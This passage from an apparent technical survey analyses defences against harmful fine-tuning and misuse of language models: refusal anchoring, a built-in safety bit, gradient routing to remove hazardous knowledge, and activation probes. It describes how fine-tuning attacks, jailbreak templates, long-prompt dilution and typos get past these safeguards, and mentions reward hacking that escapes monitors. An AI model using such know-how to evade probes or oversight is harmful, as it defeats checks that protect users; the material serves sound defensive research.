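Here $z_{t,k}$ is the current logit of refusal token $k$ at position $t$, $z^{\text{orig}}_{t,k}$ is the original model's logit, and $T$ is the length of the example. After fine-tuning on 100 very harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 62.3% of test prompts without the penalty and to none with it. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 12.7% before fine-tuning and 47.3% after fine-tuning without the penalty. With the penalty, it was 13.5% when the penalty covered "I", 7.7% when it covered "cannot", and 4.0% when it covered both.

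These results are good given how loose the constraint is. In the three-token example, holding the logit of "refuse" at 2 fixes the state's first coordinate but leaves its second free. The state could move to (2, 4), where the refusal logit is unchanged but the model complies with probability 0.88. Bach and Tran say that constraints on tokens may not be enough on their own. They also generally use a larger $\lambda$ for riskier data, but a provider may not know in advance which customers' data is risky.

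Other methods fix either more or less of this information than SBR does. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) penalises changes in hidden states along the refusal direction. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tests a penalty on changes in the probabilities of all tokens, measured on the customer's data. SBR fixes the entire final state, but only at the end of a few prompts, which is probably why it interferes so little with the customer's task.

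### From a few anchors to other harmful prompts

The anchors are the only harmful prompts in the formula. Lu and colleagues attribute the protection of other harmful prompts to their position in the final layer. They measured distances from one anchor, a question about making a bomb, and found an average of 2.5 to 100 other harmful prompts and 6.8 to 100 harmless ones. They argue that if harmful prompts form a tight cluster, holding one in place should hold its neighbours too, because networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly. But training can teach a network to separate points that start close together. The evidence that other prompts are protected is therefore experimental, and the bound on logits doesn't cover them.

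The harmless prompts also made the comparison easy, because they were film-review sentences, which differ from questions about bombs in subject, vocabulary and purpose. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts could rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 84% of the time in their own data, so much of the gap between two sets of prompts may come from wording. A harder test would have used innocent questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

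Lu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal on questions like these. In principle SBR shouldn't add many new refusals, because it holds each anchor at its own original state and doesn't pull other prompts towards that state. But it might preserve old ones. If a hospital fine-tunes a model partly to stop it refusing questions about overdoses, the penalty could make those refusals harder to remove.

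The anchors can preserve unwanted answers for the same reason. One question in the pool asks for the easiest way to put a horse out of its misery, and an aligned model may well answer it. If so, using that question as an anchor would preserve the answer rather than a refusal. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR can only keep behaviour the original model had.

### After the first token

Each stored state comes from the end of a prompt, so the penalty directly controls only the first token of the answer. It affects later tokens indirectly, through the weights that all positions share and through the refusal that the first token begins. Attention in the middle layers, which SBR does not constrain, also carries information from the prompt to later positions.

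*First Token Matters* (2026) reports that safety in some reasoning models drops sharply at the first output position, and that inserting a trained token there prevents the drop. The same token was much less effective when placed at the start of the prompt.

But a model can begin an answer with a refusal and still go on to give harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples without a defence and grouped 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to begin with a refusal. That probability was above 0.9 for 32 of the requests, yet the model went on to give harmful content in response to 22 of them.

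The researchers then tested how much of the refusal a defence needs to cover. Their own method, SAFEHOLD, uses eight harmful prompts and one fixed refusal text. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \lambda \, D_{\text{first}} + \lambda_c \, L_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $D_{\text{first}}$ measures how far the probabilities for the first answer token have moved from the original model's. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is low when the model predicts every token of the refusal text well. The table shows the share of harmful coding requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, averaged over five models and three test sets.

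| Added to the customer's loss | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.08% |
| First-token probabilities | 71.91% |
| First-token probabilities and first word piece of the refusal | 61.68% |
| Whole refusal text | 43.34% |
| First-token probabilities and whole refusal text | 23.05% |

Covering the whole refusal worked much better than covering only its start. The exact numbers are less reliable, because each configuration had one training run and the results varied erratically with the weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda_c$. With only the first-token term, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success was 77% at $\lambda$ = 0.6, 47% at 1.5 and 92% at 3.0. SAFEHOLD's good result also depends on a favourable choice of $\lambda_c$, since halving or doubling it raised attack success on all five models, in one case from 35% to 70% and 59% respectively.

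### A harsher test of the method

Tian and colleagues also re-implemented SBR, and it did far worse in their tests than in the original paper. Attack success averaged 73.06%, compared with 95.08% with no defence. Anchoring only the first-token probabilities gave almost the same result, 71.91%, as one would expect if the first position is the main limit. Lisa, which SBR had beaten easily in the original experiments, did better than SBR here, with attack success of 47.37%.

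The results varied greatly between models. On one of the three test sets, SBR reduced attack success from 98% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 97% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. It did not help Mistral-7B, where attack success was 97% with SBR and 95% without it.

Several differences made this test harder. All 300 training examples were harmful, compared with one in ten in the main experiments of Lu and colleagues. The learning rate was 20 times higher, and the models' original weights were stored at reduced precision. The test requests were about malicious code, and few questions in the original anchor pool were similar. Tian and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for SBR.

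Before fine-tuning, these models already complied with 52% of the requests, partly because the grading counted answers that engaged with the request even if they weren't clearly dangerous. SBR ties the model to its original behaviour, so 52% is roughly the best it can be expected to reach. Fine-tuning raised the rate by 43 percentage points, and SBR prevented about half of that rise. This is much weaker than the near-complete protection in the original paper, but better than it looks from the 73% figure alone.

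This study did measure over-refusal, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. With SBR, Llama-3.2-3B refused 9.2% of them after fine-tuning, up from 7.6% before, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B refused 20.5%, up from 0.4%. The second increase would be serious in a real product. However, the undefended models refused 59% on average after the same training, even though they had just learned to comply with nearly every harmful request. The harsh training had evidently damaged them in other ways, so it is hard to say how much SBR would add to over-refusal under normal conditions.

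### What the provider has to control

In a plain-language summary, Lu and colleagues write that SBR keeps a model safe however its internal settings change. This can be true only while the penalty is applied, so Zloczower and colleagues treat defences that need the provider's control as outside the open-weight setting.

A narrow safeguard may even be easier to remove than a broad one once nobody enforces it. *HARC* (2026) describes a method that strengthens the link between the harmfulness and refusal directions inside a model. Fine-tuning the protected Llama-3.1-8B on about 160 harmful examples returned it to its baseline behaviour. Undoing circuit breaking, which disturbs much more of the hidden state, took about 400. The paper attributes the difference to HARC changing only a small part of the hidden state, which preserves the model's abilities but leaves an attacker less to reverse.

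A provider that runs the training avoids this problem, but its customers may still learn how the defence works. In the experiments on SBR, the attackers used ordinary harmful data and did not try to adapt to the penalty. Lee and colleagues did test an adaptive attacker, against a repair that removes the largest components of a harmful weight change after training. The repair restored most refusals on four models, but when the attacker prepared for it on Llama-3.1-8B, the repaired model refused nothing. That attacker controlled the training procedure as well as the data. A customer of a fine-tuning service has less freedom, so the result may not carry over to SBR. Testing whether it does would require an attack that changes only the uploaded examples, on models larger than the seven or eight billion parameters that Lu and colleagues used.

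## Bottlenecks designed into the network

SBR relies on a narrow point that every language model already has. Some researchers have instead tried to build new ones, either by inserting a component that controls whether the model answers or by training the model to store chosen knowledge in a part the developer can remove.

### A safety bit halfway through the layers

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, inserted a module halfway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. The module reads the hidden states of the whole prompt and calculates a number $z_0$, which sets a single safety bit:

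$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_0 > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The upper half of the network should answer when $s$ is 1 and refuse when $s$ is 0. Whoever runs the model can read this bit as a classification of the prompt, or overwrite it to force an answer or a refusal.

The module also has a string of other bits, $u$, with no assigned meaning. It turns $s$ and $u$ into a vector $r$ for each position, which enters the rest of the network through attention:

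$$h' = \text{softmax}\!\left( \frac{(h W_Q)(r W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} \right) r W_V$$

Here $h$ stands for the hidden states from the lower half, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the size of the vectors.

Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers froze the original model and trained the module to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. A second term in the loss kept $u$ close to random coin flips to limit the information it carried. In the second stage, they took 9,000 ordinary prompts and paired each with both a helpful answer and a stock refusal. They fixed the bit at 1 for the answer and 0 for the refusal. Since both responses had the same prompt, only the bit indicated which one to predict, and the upper layers learned to follow it.

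The table shows the results on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones.

| Version | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the module | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The switch works very well, but the module is poor at judging which prompts are harmful. It wrongly refused 168 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, including a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. XSTest consists of hard cases, so the module would probably refuse a smaller share of harmless prompts in everyday use. On new prompts from its training sources, it separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly. But the safe and unsafe prompts came from different datasets, so it may have partly learned to recognise each dataset's wording.

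Across three sets of harmful questions and four kinds of prompt, the average attack success rate fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. The abstract's figure of 0–0.7% holds for only two of the three sets. On the third, the average was 6.4%, and one kind of jailbreak succeeded about 19% of the time. The same jailbreak succeeded only 5.8% of the time against the original model fine-tuned on the helpful answers alone.

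The module also made the model less capable. With the bit at 1, its score fell from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU and from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K. Feng and colleagues attribute the loss in mathematics partly to training data that contained no mathematics. That can't explain most of the loss, because the version fine-tuned on the same helpful answers without the module still scored 33.6% on GSM8K.

### What gets past the bit

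The module is less of a bottleneck than its design suggests. When the model is in use, $u$ is random and independent of the prompt, so only the $s$ part of the code depends on the prompt. Yet the model still answers questions correctly, and it gave the same answer to a question about the capital of France under ten different random settings of $u$. The content of the prompt must therefore reach the upper layers through $h$, which enters the attention step directly.

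Information about harm can take the same route. With the bit fixed at 1, the model still refused 39% of the harmful prompts, nearly as many as the original model did. This route helps because the old refusals remain as a backup when the module wrongly marks a prompt as safe. But the bit therefore doesn't contain everything the model represents about harm, so reading it gives only one of the model's judgments. The module also sets the bit once, from the prompt, and holds it for the whole answer, regardless of what the model writes.

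Feng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who holds the weights can fix the bit at 1. They note that a user who can only send prompts can't, and that a deployed system would need access controls on the bit. For that user, however, the design works much like an ordinary input classifier that returns a stock refusal, and such a classifier wouldn't lower the model's mathematics score. The paper would be more persuasive if it had compared the two using the same 36,000 training prompts. The method is also untested on larger models.

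### Gathering harmfulness into one direction

Concept concentration tries to reshape a model's hidden states without changing its architecture. Many methods that edit hidden states assume that a concept such as harmfulness lies along a few directions, as refusal roughly does. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in this assumption. Its plots of the hidden states of jailbreak and harmless prompts show a curved boundary between them, which a linear edit would handle badly.

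They also offer a proof that no edit can remove such a concept completely without doing more damage than erasing everything. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, one for whether a request is harmful and one for an unrelated topic. Replacing the first with its average removes the information about harm and leaves the topic intact. But real models don't separate the two so neatly, so the difficulty remains in practice.

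The proposed solution is to train the model on two tasks together: predicting whether the request is harmful ($Z$) and predicting whether to refuse ($Y$). Both predictions use a reshaped hidden state $\tilde{h}$:

$$\hat{Z} = \sigma(w_c \cdot \tilde{h} + b_c) \qquad\qquad \hat{Y} = \sigma(w_r \cdot \tilde{h} + \beta \hat{Z} + b_r)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and the other symbols are learned. The loss adds the errors of the two predictions and a small penalty on large weights:

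$$L = \ell(\hat{Z}, Z) + \ell(\hat{Y}, Y) + \frac{\gamma}{2} \left( \lVert w_c \rVert^2 + \lVert w_r \rVert^2 \right)$$

Yang and colleagues derive that, once training has settled,

$$\text{Cov}(\tilde{h}, Z) = (\alpha + \gamma) \, w_c$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The covariance measures how each number in the hidden state rises or falls with harmfulness. If it points along $w_c$, removing that one direction leaves nothing that a linear classifier could use.

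A non-linear classifier might still be able to identify harmful requests from the hidden state. If one number in the hidden state were +1 or −1 with equal probability for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, its covariance with harmfulness would be zero, but its absolute value would always distinguish the two. Later layers are also non-linear, so the result doesn't rule out that they could use such information.

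The experiments also don't use this loss. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the training responses so that the model first reasons about a request, lists any unsafe concepts and then refuses or answers. They fine-tuned on the rewritten text in the usual way, and they acknowledge that this differs from their theory. A plot of the middle layer does show harmful and harmless prompts more clearly separated after fine-tuning.

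The table gives the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak. ReFT trains a small edit to the hidden states, and LoFiT trains vectors that it adds to the outputs of attention heads.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, without concept reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, with it | Qwen-2.5-7B, without it | Qwen-2.5-7B, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% | 40.0% | 16.9% |
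| Circuit breaking | 7.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

The gains for ReFT and LoFiT are large, and they didn't come from the models refusing every prompt. On the Qwen model, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 32.8% to 21.2%, and Llama's average score on mathematics and coding with LoFiT rose slightly, from 43.6% to 44.3%. Circuit breaking was already better and hardly benefited. But Yang and colleagues object that it often makes the model produce nonsense in response to harmful prompts.

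The single direction probably doesn't explain the gains. A different set of safety reasoning examples brought LoFiT down to 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen, so much of the benefit seems to come from having the model reason about safety before it answers. All three methods in the table also learn their edits by training, so the results don't show what removing $w_c$ alone would do. Removing it might even make the model less safe, since the model needs some representation of harm to refuse. Someone with the weights could leave out LoFiT's added vectors, and a direction that collects information about harm would give them a clearer target. The paper's tests covered four models with seven to nine billion parameters.

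### Deciding where a model learns something

Gradient routing gives a developer something to remove before release. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parts of the network learn from which data. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each weight's update by a mask that depends on the training example $x$:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, m_i(x) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

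An example $x$ updates weight $i$ as usual when the mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 and doesn't change it when the mask is 0. If the mask for virology text is 1 only in a small region of the network, the model's knowledge of virology should end up in that region, and the developer can delete the region after training.

In an early demonstration, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters so that the token "California" updated only the weights that write to one entry of the hidden state. That entry also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not applied this restriction to those words. Adding a number to the entry steered the model towards writing about California.

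Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related material. Their explanation is that once a region has features useful for a subject, the model also uses them on unlabelled text about that subject. Those features already reduce the prediction error, so training does less to build them elsewhere in the network. Absorption is the method's main advantage over data filtering, because a filter has no effect on the text it misses.

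A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens. Deleting the region initially raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on virology text. After a brief repair on general text and retraining on two virology examples, the increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on virology text. The removal was selective in the end, but the region had clearly also contributed to predicting general text.

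*Beyond Data Filtering* improved the method by masking updates to the weights. The original version blocked gradients partway through the network, which also distorted what earlier layers learned. The developers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and routed biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. After they deleted these, an attacker needed 350 fine-tuning steps, or 92 million biology tokens, to bring the model's predictions of biology text back to normal. Recovery took 50 steps after RMU. It took 350 with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the same as with routing, but routing kept more of those subjects. An ordinary model could have reached the same level of general knowledge with about 5% less training compute.

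Some knowledge leaks into the rest of the network. One model with 64 million parameters was meant to lose its Spanish after training on data that included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. The remaining weights learned about as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but that is a very narrow range to extrapolate from.

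Removing knowledge more cleanly also weakens the full version kept for trusted users. With the strictest masks, the model before deletion was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masks raised this figure to 70%, but they also raised the figure after deletion from about 1% to 12%.

### Modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects in one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to the feed-forward network in every layer:

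$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Each $m_i$ is 1 if the provider has switched on module $i$ and 0 otherwise. Four modules give 16 combinations. A provider could give a virologist one module and a security researcher another.

The researchers used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in models with 800 million parameters. Using the compute of a single training run, GRAM came close to the results of five separately filtered models, one without any of the subjects and one for each subject. It stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly as models grew.

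GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half of the training data had no labels. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model predicted only as well as an ordinary model at 60% of its training compute. The filtered model matched the ordinary model at 85%, so GRAM had removed more. With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well. It trains a core model without the restricted subjects, then a small add-on for each one. But GRAM's modules worked better in combination, while the add-ons generally interfered with one another.

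Switching a module off offers no protection against someone who has the weights, because they can switch it back on and restore the model's usual ability in that subject, so the developer has to delete the module before release. The stripped GRAM model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model, but the attack used only about half a million tokens for each subject. Roland and colleagues expect a better-resourced attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation survives later instruction tuning and safety training.

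### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods all require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted gradient routing to models that had already been trained, with 26 to 35 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

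The method, REX, finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. It copies them, weakens the originals and continues training. During this training, hazardous text can update only the copies, and general text can update only the original experts. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies. The developer then removes the copies and uses RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains. The table covers one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Guessing on WMDP-Bio would score 25%.

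| Version | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copies removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Copies removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned with the copies attached, which are then removed | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |

Removing the copies took away only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, so much of the knowledge stayed in the original experts or in parts that REX never trains, such as attention. Reattaching the copies to the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. The copies therefore give the developer a very effective way to switch the knowledge on or off, but the developer has to keep them secret.

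Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise from 32.4% to 42.8% after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. That figure applies to a developer who still has the copies, which absorb some of the relearning before the developer removes them again. People who download the public model don't have the copies, so the 63.0% figure is a better guide to what they could recover. That is about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. The fine-tuning data was a general instruction set without its life-science parts, so an attacker with biology papers could presumably recover more. Even so, REX resisted fine-tuning better than RMU alone, which returned to 78.8%.

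General ability also falls somewhat more than the abstract implies. When the developer removes the copies from the full REX model, its MMLU score drops by less than three points, but the public model scores 5.2 points below the original. Most of the loss is in biology and health subjects.

### Routing behaviour as well as knowledge

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward and Hu, 2026) applies gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. Penalising attempts that a monitor flags can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The paper's method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and lets flagged attempts update only a removable set of added neurons, so training doesn't favour cheating that escapes the monitor.

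The experiments used models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B learned from stronger models' transcripts that contained reward hacking, without learning to reward hack itself. The method still depends on absorption when the monitor misses cheating, because the missed attempts can update the part of the model that the developer keeps.

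## Reading the hidden states with probes

Feng and colleagues had to retrain the upper half of a network around their safety bit, and the model became worse at mathematics. A probe can give a similar reading without changing the model, because it uses hidden states that the model has already computed. The provider can then block the answer, send the conversation to a slower check, or alter the hidden states so that the model refuses. But like an output classifier, a probe protects only a hosted model.

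### What a probe costs

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h_t$ at token $t$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability of harm:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Training fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. For example, if $w$ = (2, -1) and $b$ = -1, the hidden state (2, 0) scores 3, which gives a probability of 0.95, and (0, 2) scores -3, which gives a probability of 0.05.

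Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation probes need in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Probing every layer takes one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about eight billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

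Probes slow a live service more than their added arithmetic would suggest. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) added a somewhat larger probe, with about 350,000 parameters, to Reflection AI's model Beam. Their system released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared the four processors that ran the model, with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than without the probe.

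A provider can avoid waiting for the probe by letting it run behind the model, but some harmful text may then be released before the probe flags it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that supports both arrangements. A probe can run as part of generation and stop a request before the next token, or it can run separately and add no delay.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

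To stop a harmful answer partway, the probe needs a sensible score at every token, but the labels in the training data usually apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same question about chemistry, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the harmless opening towards 0.5, because half the exchanges that contain it are labelled harmful.

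Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

They also gave most of the weight in the loss to the positions with the highest averaged scores:

$$L = \sum_t a_t \, \ell(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t / \tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s / \tau}}$$

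Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss at one position, and $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

In a harmful exchange, the averaged score might be -3 at three early positions and 3 at the last. An ordinary average would give a loss of 2.30, mostly from the low early scores. With the weights, the last position counts for 99% and the loss is 0.07, so training does little to raise the early scores. If the same four scores came from a harmless exchange, the weighted loss would be 3.03, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary average. The heavier penalty for false alarms makes sense because one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

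Both changes helped, and they worked best together. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In live use, the researchers replaced the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

The probe was tested on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people paid to look for jailbreaks. Every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. Reading all the layers gave the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%, and reading fewer was consistently worse. The probe nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and did better than one about a third of that size, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The recorded attackers weren't trying to defeat this probe, so a live attacker would probably succeed more than 1.4% of the time.

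The probe's mistakes also differed from those of the text classifiers. The two text classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts more similarly than the probe and the Haiku classifier did. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's therefore caught more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers combined. This is the main reason to keep a probe even where a provider can afford a text classifier. Anthropic's later production system uses the probe's score in both stages.

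### Very long prompts

A probe can work well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long test prompts placed a request inside computer code and were up to about a million tokens long.

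| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

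The overall error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The linear probe fails because of dilution. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 tokens of code score -1, the average is still almost exactly -1. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. The MultiMax design takes the highest score instead:

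$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_t \; (v_k \cdot y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the hidden state after a small network has processed it, and each of the $H$ vectors $v_k$ can respond to a different sign of an attack. Extra harmless text can't lower a maximum over tokens, but it can raise one, because each additional token might score misleadingly high. The MultiMax probe flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts.

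The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a harmful passage has to persist for a few tokens but doesn't have to dominate the prompt. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments. Training on long prompts could also fix the problem, but it took 22 times the resources. An automated search, in which a language model wrote and revised about 2,500 probe designs, produced something close to MultiMax.

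The researchers then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified prompts with very low or very high scores, and Flash classified only those in between. This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. At its best setting, it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. The margins of error overlap at most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. OpenAI uses a similar sequence to monitor its own models. According to SecurityWeek, classifiers check the hidden states at every token the model produces and pass anomalies to automated investigators.

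### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

AI agents make the task harder because a single session may contain hours of legitimate work and one harmful step. Alfano and colleagues divided recorded sessions into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label every chunk. Their probe also keeps a memory of the session and updates it at each token.

They compared two versions of this kind of probe, one trained on chunk labels and one on a single label per session. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90. The score for recognising that a session contained harm fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.95. Chunk labels are therefore worth the labelling effort mainly for a provider that wants to interrupt one step and let the rest of the work continue.

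With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the final probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model given the same text, detected 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%), but it still detected more harmful ones when the researchers compared the two at equal false-alarm rates. For whole sessions, the detection rates were nearly equal, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3.

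This comparison favours the probe, because the same process labelled its training data and the test data. On single requests from an outside benchmark, the text classifiers did better at low false-alarm rates. They also raised fewer false alarms in 3,217 real, harmless coding sessions, where the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. Kimi classified whole sessions in that test, whereas the probe could raise a false alarm at any token.

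### Whether the last token is the right place to read

Many probes read only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. This is convenient because attention can bring information from the whole prompt into that state. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested such probes on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes, trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% when Doda placed the same requests inside jailbreak templates.

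Making the probes larger didn't reliably help. Widening the probe's middle layer from 64 to 1,024 numbers raised detection on Llama from 72.2% to 78.0% but lowered it on OLMo3 from 63.6% to 55.7%. Doda also compared the probe's weights with the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. About 96–98% of that difference, measured by squared length, lay in directions the probe couldn't read.

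The evidence seemed to be present earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request inside 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the probe fired there in every case. But it also fired somewhere in every harmless prompt from XSTest. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt therefore flagged all the jailbreaks and all of these harmless prompts. The probe was trained only on the end of prompts, so a high score in the middle means little on its own.

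This may explain why taking a maximum worked much better for Kramár and colleagues, who trained a probe specifically for it. The rule for combining positions has to be part of the training. When they trained an attention probe and switched to the maximum only afterwards, that probe flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.76% for the one trained with the maximum.

Doda's own remedy looks at how the hidden states change over the course of the user's text. It compresses each state to 64 numbers, $x_t$, and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Such a model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved conditions (two, in this case), each with its own typical values. The score compares how well the two models explain a new prompt of length $T$:

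$$s = \frac{1}{T} \Big[ \log p_{\text{harm}}(x_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(x_{1:T}) \Big]$$

Dividing by $T$ keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught at the last token | XSTest prompts flagged at the last token | Jailbreaks caught by the trajectory model | XSTest prompts flagged by the trajectory model |
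|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms on all three models. This is much stronger evidence than the raw scores provide that the middle of the prompt contains something useful. The trajectory model may still be responding partly to the jailbreak templates, which are usually longer and stranger than ordinary prompts. Testing it on harmless requests placed in the same templates would be a good way to check. Doda offers the method as a way to diagnose failures and doesn't propose deploying it.

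Even an ordinary typo can disturb a probe that reads a single position. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo sharply rotates the hidden state at the misspelled token and that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe at the last position would then be most vulnerable to typos near the end of the prompt.

### When the model detects harm but answers anyway

Sometimes the probe detects a clear sign of harm, but the model answers anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured this with three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Khmer.

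The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from hidden states in ten well-resourced languages. The same direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts fairly well in most of the other languages. But harmful prompts in those languages scored lower along this direction, often below the range in which the models usually refused. If the lower scores explain the missing refusals, a provider should be able to restore some of them by raising the scores.

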